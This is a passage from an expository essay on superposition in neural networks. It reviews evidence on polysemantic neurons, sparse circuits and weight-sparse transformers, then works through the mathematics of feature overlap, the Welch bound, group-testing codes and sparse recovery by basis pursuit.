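The study is weaker evidence of polysemantic neurons than people sometimes take it to be. Its "neurons" are coordinates of the final layer's output at a single position, where no activation function singles out the axes, so I would expect random directions to do as well as those coordinates even if nothing were in superposition. But the result is a good reason to distrust top examples. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared among the top ten sentences for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of the Quora sentences made up 48% of all top examples. Removing these outliers did not eliminate the illusion.

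Some directions kept a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation. It did for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, compared with 1.7% expected by chance, and for 1.9% of pairs in all four collections.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote a particular next word may avoid the illusion, since their role shouldn't depend on the context. Each neuron's top prompts in that study did come from at least two sources, but the study did not examine lower activations, where the French neuron would have misled us.

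### Labels for individual neurons

For some neurons, even the examples that activate them most strongly look unrelated. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings by Dreyer and colleagues about the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50. Neuron 1929 responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars, and neuron 1506 to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Clocks and combination locks might share a theme (a round dial with marks), but it's hard to see what the birds have in common with them.

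*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) groups the image patches that most strongly activate each unit. Most of the units that could be split had two or three groups. For channel 1680, two concepts accounted for about 54% and 44% of the patches, while channel 1721 in the same layer responded consistently to dog faces.

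This number isn't comparable to 245 because the baseline used only the top 50 patches per unit, and a feature with a small weight never appears among them. By the same method, our French neuron would have exactly one group. The ranking of units from least to most mixed also changed with the number of patches, and how distinct two concepts seemed depended on the language model used to compare them.

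In the largest early effort on language models, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons and released the explanations in 2023. GPT-4 based each explanation on excerpts that strongly activated the neuron. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other excerpts, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the actual activations. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports scores of at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300. Even for these neurons, the claim is only that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's behavior at its top activations.

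The low scores don't show that the other neurons are polysemantic. A neuron that represents a single concept could also score low because GPT-4, which wrote worse explanations than people did, explained it poorly. OpenAI also notes that a neuron might represent a single concept that people have no word for, which a short phrase would fail to explain.

The more recent *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) allows several explanations per neuron. It breaks a neuron's activations into simple components of meaning, groups these, and revises each group's explanation by checking it against the activations. These explanations correlate significantly better with the neuron's activations than explanations written in one pass. A longer description with feedback would probably fit any neuron somewhat better, so the gain alone is weak evidence of how many unrelated concepts are present.

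### Neurons in circuits

A neuron with no good label can still be a good unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue this for circuits, the small parts of a network that are enough to produce a particular behavior, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Most recent work on circuits first replaces the neurons with a larger set of learned directions, usually from a sparse autoencoder, on the assumption that each neuron mixes too many features to be useful.

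Arora and colleagues tested that assumption on subject-verb agreement in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They estimated each neuron's influence on this preference from 300 pairs of sentences, then froze all but the most influential neurons at their average activations and tested the model on 40 new pairs. Leaving only about 200 neurons unfrozen preserved the preference almost perfectly, and freezing only those neurons almost eliminated it. The model has about 459,000 such neurons in total. Circuits built from sparse autoencoders were no smaller than the 200-neuron circuit.

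The disagreement with earlier work comes partly from where activations are measured. Earlier comparisons used the output of a layer's feed-forward block, after a weighted sum had mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues measured immediately after the activation function, where the basis is privileged, and this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

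They also traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. From these, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of a set of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

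This is a more demanding test than a label because it involves changing the neuron and observing the result. It still involved a fair amount of human selection. Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons by hand, and the 23 neurons are fewer than a tenth of those the method found. Changing the "state" group did not alter the model's top answer. Arora and colleagues also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

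Their results don't contradict the counting argument. The argument concerns all the features that a layer represents on any input, whereas a circuit concerns the features that vary within one task, and these may be far fewer than the neurons. Restricting the inputs changes the priors in Bayes' rule as well. Suppose one of our neuron's 245 features is "a state capital comes next", and that it is on for half the inputs in some test set while the other 244 remain as rare as before. When the neuron fires, the probability of that feature is then

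$$\frac{0.5}{1 - 0.5 \cdot 0.99995^{244}} \approx 0.988$$

On ordinary text, the same neuron would give it a probability of 0.4%. A neuron can therefore be a reliable unit in a circuit for one task and have a different role in another. The approach uses inputs on which few features vary, which avoids the premise that features outnumber neurons.

Arora and colleagues also suggest that recent architectures may favor cleaner neurons. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, send each input to only some of their feed-forward blocks. That might reduce how many features are active at once, but it doesn't by itself change how many more features than neurons a model has.

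### Networks trained to have cleaner neurons

Another response is to change the network. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an activation function called SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax value. The softmax turns the layer's inputs into positive numbers that sum to 1, so a strongly active neuron suppresses the others and fewer neurons are active together. A method based on SoLU models produced explanations for many more neurons, but it failed on complex neurons in later layers, and few models use SoLU. SoLU changes neither $n$ nor $d$, so when a layer has more features than neurons, some features must still share neurons, perhaps in the weak activations that top examples miss.

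In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and restricted their connections by forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so a neuron could read from and write to just a few places. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted the training text equally well.

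In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit uses two neurons near the start of the network. One is positive at any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Whether the second neuron is shared depends again on whether we count the type of mark as one feature or as two features with opposite signs that can never be active together.

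Some, but not all, of the neurons and channels in these circuits kept a single meaning across the whole training distribution. In the circuits for harder tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several units that also had other functions, although much less than in ordinary models. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

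These networks give some reason to question the premise that $n$ exceeds $d$. When Gao and colleagues added neurons while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed, the models became both more capable and easier to interpret. Making the weights sparser at a fixed model size made the circuits smaller but the models less capable, which may mean that the models represented fewer features, although nobody counted them. Gao and colleagues suggest that features may still share neurons because a little superposition is useful to a network, or because the models are still too narrow, with thousands of dimensions where sparse autoencoders often have millions of latents.

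## How far feature directions must overlap

A rotation can create or remove neuron sharing, but it doesn't change the inner products of the feature directions. The inner products are therefore a better guide than neuron sharing to the effects of having too few dimensions.

The shortage limits how many directions can be mutually perpendicular. Take $m$ nonzero directions, all perpendicular to one another, and suppose that some weighted sum of them is zero:

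$$c_1 w_1 + c_2 w_2 + \dots + c_m w_m = 0$$

The inner product of this sum with $w_i$ is $c_i \|w_i\|^2$, because every other term vanishes. Since the sum is zero, $c_i$ must be zero, and the same holds for every other coefficient. The directions are therefore linearly independent, and a space of $d$ dimensions contains at most $d$ linearly independent vectors. If $n$ exceeds $d$, at least two feature directions overlap. Stretching or shearing the space changes the angles but can't make all the directions orthogonal, because there are still $n$ of them in $d$ dimensions.

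The argument applies to any $d+1$ of the features, so in the running example at least 121,570,560 of the roughly 500 billion pairs must overlap. (This follows from Turán's theorem, which limits how many links a network can have if it contains no fully linked group of a given size.) A layer reaches this minimum if each neuron has its own group of 244 or 245 features, all pointing along that neuron's axis. But the features in each group then share a direction, so nobody could tell them apart. A layer that keeps its features distinct must have more overlapping pairs, though each overlap can be much smaller.

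### Signal and interference

An overlap matters because of its effect on a readout. A linear readout estimates feature $i$ by a fixed weighted sum of the activations, with the weights in a vector $v_i$. Substituting $h = Wx$ splits the result into two parts, as Shi and colleagues do:

$$v_i \cdot h = (v_i \cdot w_i)\, x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j$$

The first part is the signal. The second is cross-talk from the other active features, or interference.

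The simplest way to read a feature is along its own direction, $v_i = w_i$, which is called a tied readout. In the layer with three neurons, the French question had values of 1 for "French" and 2 for "question". These two directions have inner product 0.48, so the reading for "French" is $1 + 2 \cdot 0.48 = 1.96$, nearly twice the true value. The reading for "date" is 1.6 although the text contains no date, because the "date" and "question" directions have inner product 0.8. Interference can also be negative and make a feature look weaker than it is.

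### The rank bound

Reading all $n$ features perfectly would require $V^\top W$ to equal the $n \times n$ identity matrix, where the columns of $V$ are the readout directions. But $W$ maps $n$ numbers to $d$, so $V^\top W$ has rank at most $d$, which is less than the identity's rank of $n$.

The size of the gap follows from the patterns of feature values that the readout misses completely. Because $M = V^\top W$ has rank at most $d$, there are at least $n - d$ mutually perpendicular unit vectors $u$ with $Mu = 0$. For each of them, $(M - I)u = -u$, which has length one. The sum of the squared entries of $M - I$ is at least the sum of these squared lengths, so

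$$\|V^\top W - I\|^2 \geq n - d$$

In the running example, the right-hand side is 995,904. Shi and colleagues explain that if the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, the bound means a linear readout's expected squared error, summed over all features, is at least $n - d$ times the variance of one feature. Always guessing zero gives an error of $n$ times that variance, so no linear readout can remove more than 0.41% of that error here.

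The rank bound doesn't determine whether an active feature stands out from its interference, because squared error is a misleading measure when nearly all features are absent. For evenly spread directions, the readout with the smallest squared error is the tied readout multiplied by $d/n$, which gives a reading of about 0.004 for an active feature of value 1. Shrinking every reading this way reduces the squared error by a factor of 244 but doesn't change the ratio of signal to interference.

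### Total overlap and the Welch bound

The next two bounds concern the feature directions alone. Give every direction length one, and collect all the inner products in the matrix $G = W^\top W$. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$, and at most $d$ of them are nonzero. The squares of $d$ numbers with a fixed sum are smallest in total when the numbers are equal, in this case $n/d$ each. The squared entries of $G$ add up to the squared eigenvalues, so their total is at least $d \cdot (n/d)^2 = n^2/d$. Subtracting the $n$ diagonal entries leaves

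$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \geq \frac{n(n-d)}{d}$$

For the running example, the lower bound on total squared overlap is 243,140,625, or about 243 per feature. Even the layer that stacks its features along the neuron axes comes within 495 of this minimum. Spreading the features out hardly changes the total, because a stacked feature overlaps by 1 with each of 243 or 244 others, while a spread-out feature overlaps by about $1/64$ with each of a million.

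The sum runs over $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, and the largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average one. Dividing by the number of pairs and taking the square root gives the Welch bound on the coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute inner product between two different directions:

$$\mu \geq \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}$$

With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound implies that some pair must overlap by at least 0.0156. The bound rises quickly at first and then almost stops. It is 0.0110 for 8,192 features, twice the number of neurons, and it never exceeds $1/\sqrt{d} = 1/64$ however many features there are. The smallest achievable value of the largest overlap keeps rising, so the bound is uninformative for very large $n$. Bajwa, Calderbank and Mixon (2011), in *Two are better than one*, note that no arrangement reaches the bound once $n$ exceeds $d^2$, and they prove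 a stronger bound for that range.

### Tight frames and the pentagon

Directions that attain the total-overlap bound form a tight frame, which for unit directions means $WW^\top = (n/d) I$. Their squared inner products with any unit vector then add up to $n/d$, so the directions cover the space evenly. Directions that attain the Welch bound must form a tight frame that is also equiangular, meaning that every pair has the same absolute inner product.

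A regular pentagon gives a tight frame that isn't equiangular. Its five unit directions lie in a plane, 72° apart, so each has an inner product of 0.309 with two others and $-0.809$ with the remaining two. The squares add up to 1.5 per direction and 7.5 in all, which is exactly the $5(5-2)/2$ required for a tight frame. The coherence is 0.809, well above the Welch bound of 0.612.

No other arrangement of five directions in a plane does better. Five lines through a point divide the half-turn into five angles that add up to 180°, so two of the lines are at most 36° apart, and the cosine of the angle between them is at least 0.809. Three directions at 120° do reach the Welch bound, which for them is $1/2$. Strohmer and Heath's *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication* states that $n$ real directions in $d$ dimensions can attain the bound only if $n \leq d(d+1)/2$, which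 allows at most three in a plane. Meeting this condition isn't sufficient, since it allows up to six directions in three dimensions, but no arrangement of five attains the bound there.

The limit for 4,096 dimensions is about 8.4 million, so a million features satisfy it. However, they fail a condition given in *Bounds on antipodal spherical designs with few angles* (2020), which at these sizes requires the reciprocal of the Welch bound to be an odd integer. The reciprocal is about 64.13.

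This failure matters little in practice, because one can get very close to the Welch bound. Two sets of $d$ perpendicular unit directions are mutually unbiased if every direction in one set has an inner product of exactly $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$ with every direction in the other. *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (2008) describes how to build such sets from Kerdock codes, a family of error-correcting codes. By the count in *Complex Lines with Restricted Angles* (2013), the code of length 4,096 yields 2,048 sets, or 8,388,608 directions. A million features need only 245 of these sets, and their coherence is $1/64$, or 0.0156, which is 0.2% above the bound. This is a mathematical construction and gives no evidence about the directions a trained network uses.

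### How many nearly perpendicular directions fit

Directions chosen at random also leave a great deal of room. Take evenly spread directions with random signs again, so that every entry is $1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$. The inner product of two such directions is an average of $d$ random signs. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such an average strays from zero, gives

$$P\big(|w_i \cdot w_j| > e\big) \leq 2\exp(-de^2/2)$$

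The chance that at least one of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs overlaps by more than $e$ is at most the sum of the chances for each pair, which is less than $n^2 \exp(-de^2/2)$. If $n$ is at most $\exp(de^2/4)$, the chance is below 1, so some choice of signs keeps every overlap within $e$. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* uses this standard argument to show that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

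For a layer of 4,096 neurons, the guarantee depends steeply on the permitted overlap:

| Largest overlap allowed | Directions guaranteed to fit |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 28,000 |
| 0.116 | 1 million |
| 0.15 | 10 billion |
| 0.2 | $6 \times 10^{17}$ |

The guarantee in the first row is useless, since 4,096 directions fit with no overlap at all. The numbers further down exceed any plausible count of features. Doubling the number of neurons at a fixed overlap squares the number of directions guaranteed to fit, so 8,192 neurons have room for about 780 million directions with overlaps of at most 0.1.

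The guaranteed overlap of 0.116 for a million features is more than seven times the Welch bound. Little of this gap comes from slack in the proof. *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices* (2011) shows that the largest overlap among random directions approaches $2\sqrt{\ln n / d}$, the same value as the guarantee. A more precise form of the result puts the typical maximum at about 0.111 for these sizes. But of the 500 billion pairs, fewer than a hundred should overlap by more than 0.1, and the root-mean-square overlap is $1/64$. Random directions are therefore nearly as good as the Kerdock directions on average and worse only in their most extreme pairs.

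Elhage and colleagues cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma as a reason to find superposition plausible. The lemma states that any $N$ points fit into a space of about $\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions, up to a constant factor, with every squared distance preserved to within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$. To get nearly perpendicular directions from it, start with $n$ perpendicular unit vectors in $n$ dimensions, together with the origin. After the points move to the smaller space, the inner product of two of the vectors is

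$$u \cdot v = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - \|u - v\|^2\big)$$

The first two terms are each within $\varepsilon$ of 1, and the third is within $2\varepsilon$ of 2, so the inner product is at most $2\varepsilon$ in size.

### Interference from many active features

Coherence $\mu$ measures the largest overlap between any two feature directions, but a readout receives interference from all the active features. If $k$ features are active with values between $-1$ and 1, the interference on any tied reading is at most $k\mu$. With 50 active features and random directions, this bound is $50 \cdot 0.116 = 5.8$, far more than the signal of an active feature with value 1. With the Kerdock directions, the bound is $50/64 \approx 0.78$.

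The ceiling for random directions is too pessimistic, because no feature has 50 neighbours as close as the closest pair in the layer. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) discusses a finer measure called $\ell_1$-coherence, which adds up one direction's overlaps with several others. For a typical feature among a million random directions, the 50 largest positive overlaps add up to about 3.2. If those 50 neighbours were the active features, they could make the absent feature look three times as strong as a present one. With a random set of 50, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, leaving interference of typical size $\sqrt{50}/64 \approx 0.11$. Whether the directions overlap too much therefore depends on whether the readout has to work for every set of active features or only for most of them.

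According to Bajwa and colleagues, guarantees that rely on coherence alone and hold for every set of active features cover at most about $\sqrt{d}$ active features, which is 64 here. To get a higher limit that holds for most sets, they add a second measure, average coherence. For each direction, they average its inner products with all the others, keeping the signs. Average coherence is the largest of these averages in absolute value. A low value means that positive and negative overlaps roughly balance.

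In the layer with three neurons, no inner product is negative. "Question" has inner products of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.8 with the other features, so the average coherence is 0.59. Reversing the directions of "question" and "date" lowers it to 0.2, while the coherence stays at 0.8. This doesn't create more room in the layer, but negative interference can now offset positive interference.

Spreading feature directions as far apart as possible doesn't prevent different inputs from producing the same activations, as two texts did in the layer with three neurons. Ivanitskiy and colleagues represent red, green and blue by three directions in a plane, 120° apart, the widest possible spacing. A dark red with the values $(1/3, 0, 0)$ and a salmon pink with the values $(1, 2/3, 2/3)$ both produce the point $(1/3, 0)$. The three directions add up to zero, so adding $2/3$ to all three values doesn't move the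 point. But if at most two primaries are present, each point corresponds to only one color.

### Readout directions and feature directions

A tied readout uses the same direction to represent a feature and to read it, but a network can use two different directions. The interference formula contains $v_i \cdot w_j$, so a readout direction must overlap little with the directions that represent other features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* points out that the other features' directions may overlap strongly with one another, or with the direction that represents the feature being read.

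In the layer with three neurons, any two of the "French", "dog" and "question" directions have an inner product of 0.48. The readout direction $v = (0.49,\ 0.88,\ -0.66)$ is perpendicular to "dog" and "question" and has an inner product of 1 with "French", so it reads the French question as 1.00, where the tied readout gave 1.96. However, $v$ picks up interference from "date". The "French" and "date" directions are perpendicular, so a date did not affect the tied readout, but it lowers the new reading by 0.66 times its value. With four features in three dimensions, the rank bound implies that no set of readouts can be free of interference.

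The separation can go much further. In a simplified version of the paper's construction, start with nearly perpendicular unit directions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and reserve two extra dimensions for unit vectors $a$ and $b$, perpendicular to each other and to every $c_i$. Let feature $i$ have the direction $w_i = c_i + 3a$ and the readout direction $v_i = c_i + 3b$. Then

$$v_i \cdot w_j = (c_i + 3b) \cdot (c_j + 3a) = c_i \cdot c_j$$

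and the interference is the same as if the layer had used the $c_i$ for both purposes. Yet any two feature directions now have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two readout directions, and the cosine between a feature direction and its own readout direction is 0.1. All the features share a large common component, and the readouts are blind to it.

Such arrangements need longer vectors. Here the feature and readout vectors all have length $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, so random noise in the activations disturbs the readings 3.2 times as much. The paper proves that if all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the readings are accurate, then, as in the usual picture, each readout direction nearly coincides with its feature's direction and different features are nearly perpendicular.

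Separate readout directions don't remove the limit on how many features fit. The paper uses a theorem by Noga Alon about $n \times n$ matrices with ones on the diagonal and entries smaller than $e$ in absolute value elsewhere. For $e$ between $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/2$, the rank of such a matrix must be at least a constant times $\ln n / (e^2 \ln(1/e))$. Since $V^\top W$ has rank at most $d$, the number of features with small mutual interference can grow exponentially with $d$ but not much faster.

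The distinction also affects how researchers interpret angles in trained networks. Two feature directions with a cosine of 0.9 may cause no interference if the network reads the features along other directions. Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of learned directions, use one set of weights to read each item on the list and another to write it back. The two sets often differ, and there has been some confusion over which one contains the "true" feature directions. In the additive picture, the writing weights correspond to $W$ and the reading weights to $V$, and they need not match.

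## Why sparse activity makes shared features recoverable

When features outnumber neurons, no set of weighted sums of the activations can read every feature without interference. An observer who knows that only a few features are active can do better, because this rules out most of the combinations of feature values that would produce the same activations. Suppose the observer also knows every feature direction, which nobody does for a trained network, and can use any decoder, however slow. How many features can be active at once before the observer can no longer recover their values?

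### A pair of neurons for each feature

A simple code assigns each feature a distinct pair of neurons, and an active feature adds its value to both. A layer of 4,096 neurons has $4{,}096 \cdot 4{,}095/2 = 8{,}386{,}560$ pairs, more than enough for a million features. With that many features, each neuron is shared by about 488 of them on average. If only one feature is active at a time, exactly two neurons are active, and an observer can identify the feature from that pair.

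If two features can be active together, the activations no longer always determine which features are active. When the features with pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} both have the value 1, neurons 1 to 4 all have the activation 1. The features with pairs {1, 3} and {2, 4} would produce the same activations, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. Unequal values remove this ambiguity. Values of 1 and 2 on the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce $(1, 1, 2, 2)$, and the pair {1, 3} can't give neurons 1 and 3 different activations.

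Choosing the pairs more carefully doesn't remove the ambiguity either. If we draw each neuron as a point and each feature as a line joining its two neurons, the ambiguity appears wherever four lines form a closed loop. By a theorem in graph theory, 4,096 points can have at most about 132,000 lines without such a loop, far short of a million.

### Larger sets that barely overlap

The method for recovering shared features comes from group testing. In 1943, the economist Robert Dorfman proposed screening army recruits for syphilis by testing pooled blood samples, since one negative result clears everyone in the pool. A neuron works like a pooled sample. If feature values are never negative, so that contributions can't cancel, an inactive neuron rules out every feature that would have activated it. An absent feature therefore won't be falsely detected if at least one of its neurons is inactive.

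To arrange this, each feature needs a larger set of neurons that overlaps very little with any other feature's set. William Kautz and Richard Singleton showed in 1964 how to build such sets from error-correcting codes. A small version uses 25 neurons in five groups of five. The groups are numbered 0 to 4, and so are the neurons within each group. Each feature has a rule of the form $c_0 + c_1 a + c_2 a^2$, with whole-number coefficients from 0 to 4. In group $a$, the feature uses the neuron whose number is the remainder when the rule's result is divided by 5. For example, the rule $a^2$ picks neurons 0, 1, 4, 4 and 1 in the five groups, and the rule $a$ picks neurons 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. These two features share neurons only in groups 0 and 1.

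There are $5^3 = 125$ such rules, so the 25 neurons hold 125 features. Any two different rules agree in at most two groups, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most two, which has at most two roots. Two active features can therefore cover at most four of the five neurons of any third feature. The observer reports a feature as present if all five of its neurons are active, and this method is always correct when at most two features are active.

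The same construction works for 4,096 neurons in 64 groups of 64, if we replace the remainders with a number system of 64 elements and the quadratic rules with cubic ones. This gives $64^4$, or nearly 17 million, possible features, of which we need a million. Each feature uses 64 neurons and shares at most three with any other feature. If at most 21 features are active, they cover at most 63 of an absent feature's 64 neurons, so the observer can always tell which features are present. Each active feature also has at least one neuron that no other active feature uses, and that neuron's activation is the feature's value.

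The average neuron in this layer helps represent 15,625 features, compared with 488 in the pair code. The layer as a whole is much easier to decode, even though its individual neurons are much harder to interpret.

The running example has 50 active features, more than the 21 this argument covers. That limit is low because the argument must hold even for the worst possible set of active features. If each feature's neuron in each group is instead chosen at random, 50 active features activate about 54.5% of the neurons. The chance that all 64 neurons of a given absent feature are active is then $0.545^{64}$, or about $10^{-17}$. Even with a million features to check, a false detection would happen about once in 75 billion inputs.

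### Counting patterns in bits

A count of the possible patterns shows why sparsity makes such a difference. If any combination of the $n$ features could be active, there would be $2^n$ patterns, and telling them apart would take $n$ bits. If exactly $k$ are active, it takes only

$$\log_2 \binom{n}{k} \text{ bits}$$

| Patterns allowed in the running example | Bits in total | Bits per neuron |
|---|---|---|
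| Any combination of the million features | 1,000,000 | 244 |
| Exactly 50 active features | 782 | 0.19 |

As Shi and colleagues point out, these counts limit a layer only if its activations have limited precision. If each activation has 16 bits, the layer can carry at most 65,536 bits, so no decoder could recover every combination of a million features. That many bits would still be enough to give every pattern of up to about 7,800 active features its own number, and 7,800 is nearly twice the number of neurons.

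That figure applies if the layer can assign activations to patterns in any way, but in the additive picture the activations are a sum of feature directions. With evenly spread directions and 50 active features of value 1, each activation is a sum of 50 terms of size $1/64$ and usually takes one of a few values near zero. It carries about 3.9 bits, however precisely the observer measures it. At that rate, 782 bits require at least about 200 neurons. The running example has about 20 times as many, which is more than enough by this count, but the count doesn't provide a method for decoding the activations.

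### When the activations determine the feature values

Counting on/off patterns does not show whether feature values that vary continuously can be recovered. *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) gives an exact condition for this. When feature values can be any real numbers, positive or negative, the activations determine every input with at most $k$ active features if and only if every set of $2k$ feature directions is linearly independent.

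The proof takes a few lines. Suppose two different inputs $x$ and $x'$, each with at most $k$ active features, produce the same activations. Then $W(x - x') = 0$, and $x - x'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. So some weighted sum of at most $2k$ directions is zero although its weights aren't, which means that those directions are dependent. For the converse, suppose that $2k$ directions are dependent:

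$$c_1 w_1 + \dots + c_{2k} w_{2k} = 0$$

Moving the last $k$ terms to the other side gives

$$c_1 w_1 + \dots + c_k w_k = -c_{k+1} w_{k+1} - \dots - c_{2k} w_{2k}$$

The two sides are the activations of two different inputs, each with at most $k$ active features, and no decoder could tell them apart.

In the pair code, the directions for {1, 2} and {3, 4} have the same sum as those for {1, 3} and {2, 4}, so these four directions are dependent and the code fails at $k = 2$. The layer with three neurons and the features "French", "dog", "question" and "date" also fails at $k = 2$, because four directions in three dimensions must be dependent. A French text with a date could therefore produce the same activations as a question about a dog.

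By the same reasoning, a layer with at least $2k$ features needs at least $2k$ neurons, and $2k$ can be enough. One choice that works gives each feature $j$ its own number $t_j$ and the direction

$$w_j = (1,\ t_j,\ t_j^2,\ \dots,\ t_j^{d-1})$$

Any $d$ of these directions are linearly independent, however many features there are. So 100 neurons could represent a million features with 50 active at once, and 4,096 neurons could represent 2,048 active features at once.

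Those numbers depend on exact arithmetic. In the smallest case, there are two neurons, one feature is active, and feature $j$ has direction $(1, t_j)$. The first activation is the feature's value, and the second divided by the first is $t_j$, which identifies the feature. If a million values of $t_j$ are spaced evenly between 0 and 1, neighbours differ by about one millionth, so an observer who knows the ratio only to within 0.001 is left with about 2,000 candidates. Linear independence requires only that no nontrivial combination of $2k$ directions equals zero, so it still allows combinations that are nearly zero.

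Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) show in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that sparse recovery can be stable under noise when the input is sparse enough and the directions are favorably arranged. They accept that it can't be stable for arbitrary directions.

The other difficulty is that an observer must, in general, search through sets of $k$ features until one reproduces the activations, and the running example has about $10^{235}$ such sets. Donoho and Tanner (2006), in *Thresholds for the Recovery of Sparse Solutions via L1 Minimization*, describe exhaustive search for the sparsest solution as intractable and NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

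### Basis pursuit

Basis pursuit avoids the search by replacing the number of active features with a quantity that is easier to minimise. Among all lists of feature values $z$ that reproduce the activations, it chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute values:

$$\min_z \sum_i |z_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad Wz = h$$

This is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves efficiently. In the running example, it has two million unknowns (a positive and a negative part for each feature value) and 4,096 equations.

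It isn't obvious that a small sum should lead to a sparse answer. The French question in the three-neuron layer had the values 1 for "French" and 2 for "question", which gave the activations $(0.6,\ 2.0,\ 1.6)$. In the order French, dog, question, date, every list of values that reproduces these activations has the form

$$(1 + t,\ \ -0.75t,\ \ 2 - 1.33t,\ \ 1.52t)$$

for some number $t$. The sum of absolute values is 3 at $t = 0$ and larger everywhere else, so basis pursuit returns the true values $(1, 0, 2, 0)$. Minimising the sum of squares instead gives $t = 0.30$ and the values $(1.30,\ -0.22,\ 1.61,\ 0.45)$, in which a dog and a date have appeared from nowhere. The square of a small number is tiny, so least squares readily spreads the values over many features. With absolute values, making an absent feature slightly active costs as much per unit as making an active feature stronger.

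Basis pursuit also makes mistakes. For the French text with a date, the true values are 0.60 and 0.91, which add up to 1.51. A question about a dog, with values 0.45 and 0.80, produces the same activations, and its values add up to 1.25. Basis pursuit picks the smaller sum, so it returns a question about a dog for either text.

Basis pursuit recovers the true feature values when every change that leaves the activations unchanged would raise the sum of absolute values. Such a change is a nonzero list $v$ with $Wv = 0$. Adding $v$ to the true values raises the sum by $|v_i|$ for each absent feature and lowers it by at most $|v_i|$ for each active one. The sum therefore rises if less than half of the total $\sum_i |v_i|$ falls on the active features. If, for every such $v$, less than half of the total falls on any set of $k$ features, basis pursuit recovers every input with at most $k$ active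 features. If this condition fails for some $v$ and some set, then for some input basis pursuit returns the wrong values or another answer ties with the true one.

In the three-neuron layer, $v$ is always a multiple of $(1,\ -0.75,\ -1.33,\ 1.52)$, whose absolute values add up to 4.6. No single entry's absolute value reaches half of that total, so basis pursuit recovers any single active feature. The absolute values for "French" and "date" add up to 2.52, which is more than half, and basis pursuit got this pair wrong.

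### The coherence guarantee

A layer with a million features has far too many lists $v$ to check one at a time. The coherence $\mu$, the largest overlap between two directions of length one, limits all of them at once. Taking the inner product of $Wv = 0$ with $w_i$ shows that $v_i$ must cancel the overlaps from all the other entries:

$$|v_i| = \Big|\sum_{j \neq i} v_j\, (w_i \cdot w_j)\Big| \leq \mu \sum_{j \neq i} |v_j|$$

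Adding $\mu|v_i|$ to both sides and rearranging gives $|v_i| \leq \frac{\mu}{1 + \mu} \sum_j |v_j|$. No single entry can hold a large share of the total, and $k$ entries together hold less than half if

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

When this condition holds, the activations determine the feature values, and basis pursuit finds those values. The condition comes from the same line of work by Donoho and Elad.

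The guarantee is easy to apply to known directions because it requires only their inner products, but it is weak. Even if a million directions in 4,096 dimensions had the lowest coherence the Welch bound allows, $1/\mu$ would be about 64.13 and the guarantee would cover at most 32 active features, fewer than the 50 in the running example. Random directions have a coherence of about 0.111, so the guarantee covers only about five active features. The sets of 64 neurons with at most three in common have a coherence of $3/64$, so it covers 11, although the direct argument about silent neurons covered 21 for nonnegative values.

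Recovery may still succeed beyond those numbers. The proof assumes that every overlap is as large as the largest one and that all of them add up in the worst possible way. For most directions, both assumptions are far from true.

### Restricted isometry

A stronger guarantee uses a property of many directions together. The matrix $W$ is restricted-isometric of order $m$ with distortion $\delta$ if

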